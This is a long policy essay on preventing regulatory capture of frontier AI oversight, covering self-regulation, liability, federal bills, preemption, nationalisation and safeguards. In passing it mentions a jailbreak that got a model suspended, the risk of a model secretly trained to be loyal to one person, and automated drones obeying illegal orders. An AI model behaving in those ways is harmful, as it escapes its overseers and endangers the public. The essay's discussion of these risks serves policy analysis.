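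An AI version of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, would have no comparable federal law to enforce and no established agency above it unless Congress created both. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which found "little evidence" that FINRA can adequately police brokers even with the SEC overseeing it. The group expects an AI version without such an agency to be weaker still.

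The small number of frontier developers is another problem. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without much effect on its budget. If five AI developers shared the costs of a voluntary body equally, its staff would know that any developer that left would take a fifth of the budget with it. Compulsory membership and fees set by law would remove this threat, but the developers would still have influence if they wrote the standards.

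### Markets for private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, try to combine public control over goals with private expertise. They argue that governments struggle to turn laws into technical requirements, but that leaving the standards to industry lets companies make choices that belong to voters.

In their system, a government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. It would license private regulators that could achieve them, and companies would have to buy oversight from one. The regulators would compete to invent better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. The government would audit the regulators' results and could take away a licence.

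This could work well for fraud, which happens often enough to measure, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose developers under a strict private regulator have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and developers under a lax one have a 2% chance. After five years, the lax regulator would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 98% for the strict one. A government that judged the regulators by their records would usually be unable to tell them apart, and developers would have good reason to choose the lax one if it was cheaper.

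The way the government pays private regulators could make developers more or less likely to shop for lenient ones. In *Both eyes open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han used a game-theory model to compare two ways of paying them. One pays regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. The other pays them unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught.

Suppose thorough checking costs a regulator $2 million, the reward is $10 million, and a developer behaves safely only if its regulator is thorough:

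| Payment rule | Thorough regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only for catching unsafe behaviour | −$2m | $0 |
| Pay unless the government finds a missed danger; it finds half of them | $8m | $5m |
| Same rule, but the government finds a tenth of them | $8m | $9m |

Under the first rule, a thorough regulator ends up worse off than a careless one, because it makes the developer behave and then has nothing to catch. The alternative rewards thoroughness, but in this example only if the government discovers at least a fifth of the dangers that private regulators miss. The government therefore still needs good testers of its own, who might recheck some models or plant flaws to see whether the private regulators find them.

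Ball proposes a voluntary version in which developers could choose oversight by one of several government-authorised private bodies and, in return, gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Developers that stayed out would face their ordinary legal risks. California's SB 813 offers weaker protection, since an audit counts only as evidence in court.

Ball includes safeguards against private bodies competing to be lenient, but legal protection makes that competition more dangerous. A lenient evaluator in Anthropic's plan would give a developer a good report, while a lenient body in Ball's plan could also take away some victims' right to compensation. The protection seems worth granting only where the government can check a body's work before harm occurs and withdraw the protection if that work was inadequate.

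### Leaving it to the courts

Liability law needs no new agency. People harmed by an AI system can sue, and a developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care without officials telling it how. Courts are also fairly hard to capture, because a company doesn't know in advance who the jurors will be and so can't offer them future work, though it can more easily lobby legislators for immunity.

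Ball argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that lawsuits may blame the wrong party. Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money, which in AI is likely to be the company that trained the model rather than the customer who misused it. Investors who fund lawsuits for a share of the damages can also keep cases going longer and pay for more expert witnesses.

For very large harms, liability has a more basic limit, which is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a safeguard would remove a 1% chance of a disaster. The table shows how much the safeguard is worth to the public, and the most that a developer worried only about damages would spend on it:

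| Size of disaster | Value to the public | Developer worth $1 trillion | Developer worth $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| $500bn | $5bn | $5bn | $50m |
| $5 trillion | $50bn | $10bn | $50m |

A smaller company has much less reason to guard against a large disaster because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Even the figures for the richest developer are probably too high, since its shares would collapse after a catastrophe. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm, which might be impossible if it had only helped somebody make a virus. Compulsory insurance could help with disasters of a few billion dollars, but an insurer's money is limited too.

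Liability therefore works better alongside regulation than instead of it. Amodei takes this view, writing that developers should pay when they fail to take reasonable care and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

### Amodei's November principles

On 30 November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law, which go further than his June plan:

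- developers would assess risks before they train or deploy advanced models
- independent testers would check models, and the government could block unsafe ones
- embedded evaluators would have employee-like access to each developer
- a new frontier model could not help build a more capable successor for 60 to 90 days
- developers would have to meet safety standards before they trained or deployed more capable models

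Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next flagship model until January. With this delay, Anthropic is itself trying out a version of the waiting period.

Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that it has enough force. He asks who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough, because a developer could write one that met the rules but revealed little. He points out that Anthropic already keeps two safety documents, one written for California's SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy. He adds that the major developers already test their models, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. Amodei's plan includes a power to block releases, but Mowshowitz's objection still applies if nobody can show that a model failed a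 test.

Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objected to the speed limit, calling the waiting periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations of models a year and a 60-day wait about six, which would hardly slow a developer that now releases a few major models a year. The limit would matter more if AI began to produce a new generation every few weeks.

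Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that the plan could lead to "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies continue to act dangerously but with official approval. They argue that nobody yet knows how to predict reliably what a model might do. They are predicting capture, not showing that it has happened, but a weak test that the government endorses could be worse than no test if customers stopped asking their own questions.

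Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked the essay but said Anthropic's lobbying contradicted it. He said the company had supported only one federal bill, an October draft from industry that would override some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophe was imminent. If he is right, the draft conflicts with Anthropic's June framework, which opposed overriding state laws without a rigorous federal regime. As an easy test, Bullock suggested writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

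### What Congress is considering

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review.

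The bill grew out of a longer draft from June, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes. Under the draft, licensed auditors would check large developers every six months, with full access to records and staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee the system and receive $300 million over three years. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, whereas Illinois caps the total fine for a first violation at $1 million.

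Senate negotiators were considering stronger regulation in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government stop unsafe releases, but would also override state laws. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft would require audits of high-risk systems for political bias and override only state laws that conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

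Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forcibly dissolved, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty".

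A flat ban leaves officials less to bargain over than case-by-case approval does, so it might be harder to capture. But companies would have an enormous stake in how the law defines the banned systems. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Depending on how officials read "broad range", the ban might cover models on sale today. The department would have an advisory board of AI experts, many of whom might have worked for the affected companies.

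These proposals will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats will then have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. A federal law will therefore probably need Republican support, and many Republicans want it to limit what states can do.

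### Should a federal law override the states?

Supporters of preemption argue that companies need one set of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that differing state laws on other digital technologies have proved costly and confusing in America. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules could be especially expensive for small businesses.

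The tech trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so nearly all of the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate also covers AI laws in general, not just those on frontier safety. The three state frontier safety laws share most of their wording, so the argument that companies face a patchwork of different rules is weaker for them.

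Opponents say Congress is too slow to be the only legislature allowed to act. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and let states handle matters such as fraud and children's safety. Mowshowitz would do nearly the opposite, accepting federal rules on deepfakes and child safety but leaving states free to regulate frontier risks.

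Preemption also affects how easily industry could capture the rules. If one federal law replaces all state laws, companies have to weaken only that law, and the weak version could stay in force for years. If states can add to the federal law, a company that weakens it still has to persuade legislators in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield. This protection is imperfect because states copy each other's concessions to industry, as New York did with California's.

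Congress could instead set a floor, which guarantees a minimum everywhere but lets states go further. Amodei now favours one for most areas. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of changes that would turn the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a floor, so that state laws offering more protection would survive. This would remove most of the danger that a weak federal law blocks stronger state laws, but also much of what the technology industry hoped to gain from the bill. Even before the change, CCIA was not among the organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the bill.

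## Should the state direct or own frontier AI development?

Under most plans for regulating frontier AI, companies choose what to build and the government limits how they may do it. Under state direction, the government decides who builds frontier AI, with what resources and at what pace. For example, requiring a model to pass a biological-weapons test is regulation, while taking chips from a chatbot company and giving them to a government vaccine project is state direction.

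Ball makes a similar distinction in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, using the economist Friedrich Hayek's terms. A process-oriented system sets rules for solving problems and settling disputes, while a goal-oriented system pursues particular ends. Some measures fall in between, such as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a model can help build its successor, which would set part of the pace of development but leave companies to choose everything else.

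### From a small shareholding to a national laboratory

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. It specifically suggested long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with priority access to supplies. These measures would have done more to speed up the existing companies than to replace them with a government laboratory like the one that built the atomic bomb.

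The proposals of 2026 mostly concern ownership. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies through a one-time tax payable in shares. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Altman has proposed a much smaller version, in which each leading AI company would give 5% of its equity to a US public fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). President Trump answered "I might" when TIME asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

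Others want to go further. The journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) and argues that "oligarchs" should not control it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively favours a joint project by several countries and drafts a treaty to create one.

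| Proposal | What governments would get | Who would decide what to build |
|---|---|---|
| US-China commission | A programme to reach AGI | Government sets the goal; companies do the work |
| Altman | 5% of each leading company | Companies |
| Sanders | 50% of the largest AI companies | Companies, but a public commission votes half the shares |
| Ackerman | Full ownership | One government |
| MacAskill | A shared project | Several governments together |

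### How would planners know what to build?

Economists have argued about state direction for more than a century. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Ludwig von Mises claimed that a state owning all the means of production couldn't tell which projects were worth their cost. Nobody would buy or sell mines, machines or factories, so these would have no market prices. Planners considering a new railway could count the iron and labour it would need and the coal and labour it would save, but they would have no common unit for comparing the two.

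The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. They would announce a price, raise it if buyers wanted more than producers offered, and lower it if buyers wanted less. Suppose that at a price of p dollars a tonne, factories want 100 − 2p tonnes of steel and mills offer 3p:

| Planners' price | Factories want | Mills offer | Next step |
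|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 40 tonnes | 90 tonnes | Lower the price |
| $15 | 70 tonnes | 45 tonnes | Raise the price |
| $20 | 60 tonnes | 60 tonnes | Keep it |

In 1967 Lange added that a computer could solve the equations for a whole economy in less than a second, and described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. He admitted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer.

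Hayek doubted that planners would get truthful figures from factory managers for their equations. Jacek Kochanowicz, in a 1990 introduction to Mises, summarises Hayek's objection that the state would need an army of controllers to check the managers' reports. The government faces the same problem on a smaller scale in Laffont and Tirole's model, where only the firm knows its costs.

Much useful knowledge never reaches a report. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the example of a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Planners who work from national statistics won't know about the spare space. Prices can coordinate people without anyone collecting such facts. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why.

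### Which of these arguments apply to a single AI project?

Mises's argument is about a whole economy, as he acknowledged. He called the state-owned firms of his time an "oasis" in a market society, able to calculate because they could see market prices. A national AI laboratory could likewise buy electricity, chips and researchers' time at market prices and calculate its costs.

But Mises also thought that state firms adopted technical improvements because they saw them work in private firms. A national laboratory that absorbed every private developer would have nobody to copy. If it were also the only buyer of the most advanced chips, their price would no longer reflect what they could be worth to anyone else.

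Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose them. Training a frontier model depends heavily on scientific and engineering knowledge, so his argument against central planning is fairly weak against a government laboratory that only trains models. It is much stronger against officials who decide how hospitals, farms and small businesses should use the models. This favours a state project limited to training models, which many companies could then adapt and sell.

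Lange's best argument for state direction concerns long-term investment. Prices reflect current conditions, but a large investment changes those conditions, as the television industry created the demand for television sets. Current sales of AI models are similarly a poor guide to the value, or the danger, of a system that could do most human work. But planners can't predict the future either, and private investors already bet enormous sums on AI that may take years to pay off.

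### Would one project be safer?

The strongest reasons to merge frontier developers are safety and democratic control, rather than efficiency. A single project wouldn't have to rush a release to beat a domestic rival. It could also slow down without needing an agreement between competitors, which might break antitrust law. And there is a good democratic argument that elected officials should control frontier AI, because it endangers people who never chose to use it.

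Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper accepts that merging would probably reduce racing among Western companies. But teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could also slow companies that stay separate. Competition also has some safety benefits, because developers examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

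The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might get further ahead and have more time to pause before the most dangerous stage, but China could respond by pooling its own. Suppose America is six months ahead and pooling gains it four more, but China's response gains China five. The American lead would shrink to five months. A project justified as a way to beat China might also be politically difficult to stop.

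Security has a similar problem. Suppose that each of three developers has a 10% chance a year of losing its model weights to a foreign spy service. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27% (1 − 0.9³). A single project would therefore be safer even if its risk were twice that of each company. But spies would try harder to steal its weights, perhaps hard enough to push the risk above 27%. Alternatively, the government could help several companies protect their weights, or require them to do so.

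### What would competition have corrected?

When nobody knows which research idea will work, more independent attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds. If five developers each had a 30% chance of finding a reliable way to control advanced models, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 83%. A project that backed only two such attempts would have a 51% chance.

A government can fund several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did when it used different methods to enrich uranium while also producing plutonium. But the project had a clear goal, and its scientists could test whether the bomb worked. Researchers at an AI laboratory may disagree about whether a model is safe, and one director could cancel the team that has the right answer.

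Rivals also find each other's mistakes. Amazon, for example, found the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5. A single project would leave fewer outsiders with the skill or motive to look for such flaws.

Adam Thierer points out in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that major technological revolutions, especially in communications, eventually bring calls for political control. That history is a reason to be sceptical of the latest calls, but not a conclusive one, because no earlier communications technology could break into a company's servers without a person directing it.

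### Who would control the controllers?

Forethought's main reason for opposing a single project is that it would concentrate power. One organisation with close ties to the government would hold the most capable AI and have no Western competitor. Its leaders would have less reason to sell their best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. They could also more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to a particular person, because fewer independent experts would be able to detect it.

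Amodei warns that soldiers may refuse an illegal order to act against their own citizens, but a fully automated army of drones might obey it. He worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and wants checks on both. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, because Anthropic would lose its independence if the government nationalised it, but the drone example doesn't depend on his motives.

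Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows that independence from the state can be valuable. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse the military's request and then go to court, whereas the head of a national laboratory who refused the same request could simply be fired.

Forethought thinks merging would probably do more harm than good, but stresses how uncertain this is. A crucial assumption is that the risk of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals is below 10%. Someone who put that risk at 50% could accept the whole analysis of power and still prefer one project, if it made such a catastrophe much less likely.

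Some people argue that training costs will eventually force developers to merge anyway, so governments should start designing a good single project now. Forethought disagrees because, if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue equally and both cover their costs. Governments could design a less dangerous central project that would only train and test models and would have to share near-frontier versions with competing companies. However, a government could later remove those limits because they would be its own policy.

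An international project would make it harder for one president to take control. But its members would have to agree before acting, and every additional country with access would give spies another target. Physicists have long shared research at CERN, the European laboratory, but CERN publishes its results openly, which an AI project trying to prevent theft couldn't do. The race would continue if China stayed outside, but including China would require each side to trust a rival with the technology it most feared that rival would misuse.

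### Can the public own shares without running the company?

The US government already owns shares in dozens of companies. By October 2026, it had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, worth around $30 billion in total, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The largest deal in the chip industry gave it 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board. That stake had since risen in value to roughly $41 billion.

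Kalash's article for Tech Policy Press, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), describes such deals, along with subsidies, government contracts and export controls, as nationalisation by degrees. India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. A government that pays for a company's computing power has a fair claim to some of the profit, but owning shares gives it a reason to protect that profit.

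In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". This conflict of interest would grow with the size of the stake. The federal government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits. Owning 5% of the shares would raise its total claim on those profits to about 25%, while owning half would raise it to about 60%. With a large stake, the government would therefore lose much more money by ordering a costly safety delay.

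A tax applies to every profitable company, whereas a government shareholding can favour one over another. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, officials would gain by treating OpenAI more gently. Altman's plan reduces that problem by including all the leading developers, but it could still give officials a reason to protect them from newcomers.

Kalash suggests keeping any shares in a separate fund with limited voting rights, so that the officials who regulate companies don't manage the investment. Sanders' bill, by contrast, would have a seven-member commission vote the public's shares to block harmful decisions, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the commission's members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm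 them. Either kind of fund can share AI's profits, but only one that votes actively can also reduce AI's dangers, and it needs much stronger protection from political pressure.

A fund that owned half of every leading developer could slow the race between them without merging them. It would gain little when one developer took customers from another, so it would have less reason than an ordinary shareholder to push for faster releases. This weaker interest in competition could also lead to higher prices and worse products.

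Sanders's office estimates that paying out 5% of a $7 trillion fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. It says companies, not the government, would bear any fall in value. The government would get the shares through the tax, so it wouldn't lose money it had paid for them, but households that relied on the payments would be worse off if the shares fell. Those households might therefore oppose safety rules that threatened AI companies' profits. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad, and investors who feared a second tax might well prefer another country.

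### The agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the best-known example of an overseer that was also a developer. It took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories at the start of 1947, when only the government could legally own nuclear reactors. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from its dangers.

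The two jobs soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's safety advisers reported that they didn't have enough information to be sure it could operate there without endangering the public. The AEC allowed construction anyway and at first withheld the report. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, although nobody was hurt.

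The public had even less protection at plants the government owned. In December 1949 operators at Hanford, the AEC's plutonium plant in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret military experiment. People who lived nearby didn't learn of it until 1986.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a different agency. Five years later, after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential commission found that the AEC's old promotional attitude still influenced some of the regulator's work. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the AEC, and the move didn't immediately change how they thought.

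Industry capture explains only part of this record. In the mid-1950s the nuclear power industry barely existed, and the AEC had to persuade hesitant electricity companies to join it. AEC officials wanted their own programme to succeed, which could make them lenient even when no company had offered them a job or asked for a favour.

A national AI laboratory would create the same temptation. Congress could give a separate agency the power to stop the laboratory's work, but the agency might struggle to use that power against a project the president considered vital to national defence. Officials can confront a private developer more easily, because they don't have to admit a government mistake when they find a fault in its model. This seems a good reason to leave development outside government for as long as regulation can manage the danger.

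### How far does China direct its AI companies?

China's government steers its AI industry much more than the US government does. *Full Stack* (RAND, 2025) describes how the state supports every level of the industry, from chips to applications. State funds invest in companies, and local governments subsidise computing power. Developers must also register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, although that is regulation and has much to do with political content.

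Even so, China has not merged its leading developers into one project. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund and competes with Alibaba, Moonshot and others. Its founder could pursue research that officials had not chosen, which is the kind of freedom Hayek thought would be lost under central planning.

Government pressure has sometimes held companies back. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The attempt failed, and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's chips for training, which delayed the model. Officials may still think the delay was worthwhile if it helps build a supply of chips that the United States can't cut off.

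China's example therefore does little to support the claim that America needs a single national project to keep up. Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier while competing with each other, and an American project might lead the Chinese government to merge them.

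## Which safeguards make capture less likely?

As long as private companies build frontier AI, their overseers will need protection against capture. Researchers have proposed many safeguards but tested few of them in AI. Wei and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary, and their interviewees thought specific measures could do little about cultural capture. Most safeguards have drawbacks, and some interfere with others.

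### Testers and computers of the government's own

Technical staff protect an agency against information capture, because officials who can run their own tests don't have to accept a developer's account of a model. Wei and colleagues consider this urgent and suggest fully funding NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, and building public computing infrastructure. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, though the cluster would be mainly for research.

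The US and British testing bodies already employ specialists. But the AI Now Institute points out that companies such as Scale AI set or helped set many of the standards these bodies use.

The FAA's failure to understand MCAS is a good argument for more expertise, but it matters who pays for the experts. Wei and colleagues report that technology companies have funded technical posts in Congress, and a former congressional staffer told them that extra expertise sometimes makes the strictest regulation less likely. The experts may have spotted bad ideas, or they may have brought in the industry's views. An agency also needs lawyers who understand the engineers. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that computer scientists can propose solutions that are infeasible or illegal.

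### Limits on changing sides

Restrictions on revolving-door employment make it harder for a company to reward an official with a job. The best evidence that such rewards matter is that American patent examiners did favours for their future employers. US federal law already bars former officials from representing a company on specific matters they handled in government, but they can usually still work for the company.

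One person Wei and colleagues interviewed said that conflict-of-interest reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices don't know what the jobs involve. Training those offices would cost little. Higher pay for regulators would cost more, but it would make leaving less tempting without banning it.

The main drawback of a ban is lost expertise. Reiss (2012) argues that industry can help regulators avoid unintended consequences, and that whether a close relationship serves the public is an empirical question. Imposing a blanket ban means assuming that such relationships never serve the public.

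### Who pays the overseer?

A compulsory levy protects an agency from companies that threaten to withdraw voluntary funding, and from legislators whom companies have persuaded to cut its budget. New York will fund its new oversight office by charging large developers in proportion to their size, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

The levy works only if it comes without conditions, such as the review deadlines that the FDA accepted in return for drug companies' fees.

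### Publishing meetings and advice

If officials publish whom they met and what advice they received, critics can answer arguments that companies would otherwise make in private. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough. One thought disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly, but another said strictly enforced American laws on lobbyists and foreign agents had worked.

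Senior European Commission officials already publish their meetings. These records showed how much more access industry had than anyone else, but publishing them didn't correct the imbalance. None of the three American state laws requires officials to publish their contacts with developers.

A public record of conversations between officials and companies may start too late if it starts with the first draft of a law. A European policy expert told Wei and colleagues that the stage before drafting is potentially the most important, because it determines what the law will look like. But publishing earlier conversations may lead officials to stop asking companies frank questions.

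### A formal seat for the public

Rotating an agency's staff or limiting their discretion can help prevent capture, but it also makes useful cooperation with companies harder, as Ayres and Braithwaite argue in *Tripartism* (1991).

One proposed safeguard is to give a public-interest group the same information the agency has, a place in negotiations and its own power to sue companies. A company that had won over the agency would still have to worry about the group.

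The group doesn't have to attend every meeting. In the early 1980s, one of the two scholars worked for an Australian consumer federation that could afford to join only about 50 standards committees at a time. The standards body still warned it about other committees that mattered to consumers, because the federation would probably have found out about them later and caused political trouble.

Laffont and Tirole's condition shows how much this threat could be worth. In the earlier example, the government tester needs a $20 million reward to report a flaw because silence is worth $100 million to the developer. If a public-interest group has a 50% chance of exposing the flaw in time, silence is worth only $50 million on average, and a $10 million reward is enough.

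Ayres and Braithwaite call their case purely theoretical, and critics doubt it would work. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underestimate the subtle influence of interest groups. *Empowering Stakeholders* finds that such arrangements need, at a minimum, local issues, groups willing to cooperate, and a way to exclude fringe groups. Frontier AI is not a local issue, and its critics disagree about whether to ban advanced systems or just test them.

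Somebody also has to choose and fund the group. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that donations from an AI company's staff could become the main funding for organisations meant to oversee that company. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. Ayres and Braithwaite mention an alternative in which every citizen would get a voucher and the state would pay its value to the group that citizen chose.

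The EU AI Act creates an advisory forum that includes civil society but can only advise. California, New York and Illinois give public-interest groups no comparable role in enforcing their frontier laws.

### More than one overseer

Several overseers with overlapping powers are harder to capture than one. Bryson (2026), in *Notes for UN Global Dialogue on AI*, writes that concentrating power makes capture easier and that differences between regulators can be useful. The Boeing case supports this, because foreign regulators grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did.

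Regulators in the EU and three American states already oversee frontier developers, but these overseers are not fully independent of each other. According to Davis Polk, New York's office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative to its own requirements, so a weak federal standard could weaken New York's oversight too. Government Technology reports that the federal government has also threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that defy its order limiting their AI laws.

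Overlap costs developers money, can give them conflicting instructions and weakens the reward for cooperating with any one overseer.

### Protecting people who report

Whistleblowers can defeat information capture by telling overseers what a company has withheld. SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so an employee who tells METR about the same danger may not be protected. This gap is serious now that companies are hosting embedded evaluators. New York's law has no whistleblower rules.

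Rewards can lead to more cases. After Congress revived a law that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud and keep part of the money, Ayres and Braithwaite saw a "rash of private prosecutions", mostly of defence contractors. The increase shows that people respond to rewards, but not how many of their accusations were true. The main drawbacks of encouraging people to come forward are false reports and leaked trade secrets.

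### Should the rules expire?

A captured or outdated rule can last for decades, as the Civil Aeronautics Board's did. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that agencies avoid updating their rules because the procedure has become slow and legally risky, and instead issue informal guidance, which is less accountable. It proposes writing fewer rules for particular technologies and relying on general law. A milder remedy is to set a fixed date for review. Under SB 53, California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions.

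For safety duties, a compulsory review seems better than an expiry date, because a law with an expiry date lapses unless legislators renew it. A company that wants weaker safety rules would only have to block the renewal, which is usually easier than winning a repeal. An expiry date is useful against a licensing rule that protects established companies, since they would have to defend the rule again.

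### Should officials keep their distance?

Wei et al. and Birhane et al. both want more transparency and a stronger civil society, but they disagree about how close officials should be to companies. Wei et al. think some industry participation is desirable and want any limits on staff movement balanced against the need for expertise. Birhane et al. draw on tobacco control, where researchers have called for separating public and private interests and for binding rules on contact between officials and industry. They also want conflicts of interest declared throughout rule-making.

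Tobacco is an imperfect comparison for frontier AI because health officials can study smokers without a cigarette company's help, but an AI tester needs the developer's model and records. Rules on overseers' contact with developers therefore make more sense than a general policy of avoiding contact.

The two groups also disagree about how far capture has gone. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees did not think American policy was captured in early 2024. Birhane and colleagues think capture is well under way with governments' help, which makes it hard to rely on those governments to adopt safeguards. They also recommend protests, lawsuits and public campaigns. They cite strong evidence that climate activism can change public opinion but only moderate evidence that it can influence voting. They concede that campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies have often fallen short.

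*Policy-making as Power-building* suggests combining these approaches. It argues that shielding officials from wealthy interests is not enough without opposing groups that can resist those interests, and that government institutions can help such groups grow. A funded public seat would be one way to do this.

### Are AI safety rules especially easy to capture?

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, his reasons are that the subject is technically complex, the stakes are high and a few companies hold most of the power. Those companies could use safety rules to shut out smaller developers, and Metcalf finds existing proposals for preventing this inadequate. The R Street Institute makes a related argument, casting AI safety advocates as the Baptists in Yandle's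 story.

In-house experts are a good way for an agency to handle the complexity of frontier AI. A levy and overseers with overlapping responsibilities make the agency less dependent on any one company, but it will still have to deal with the same few developers year after year.

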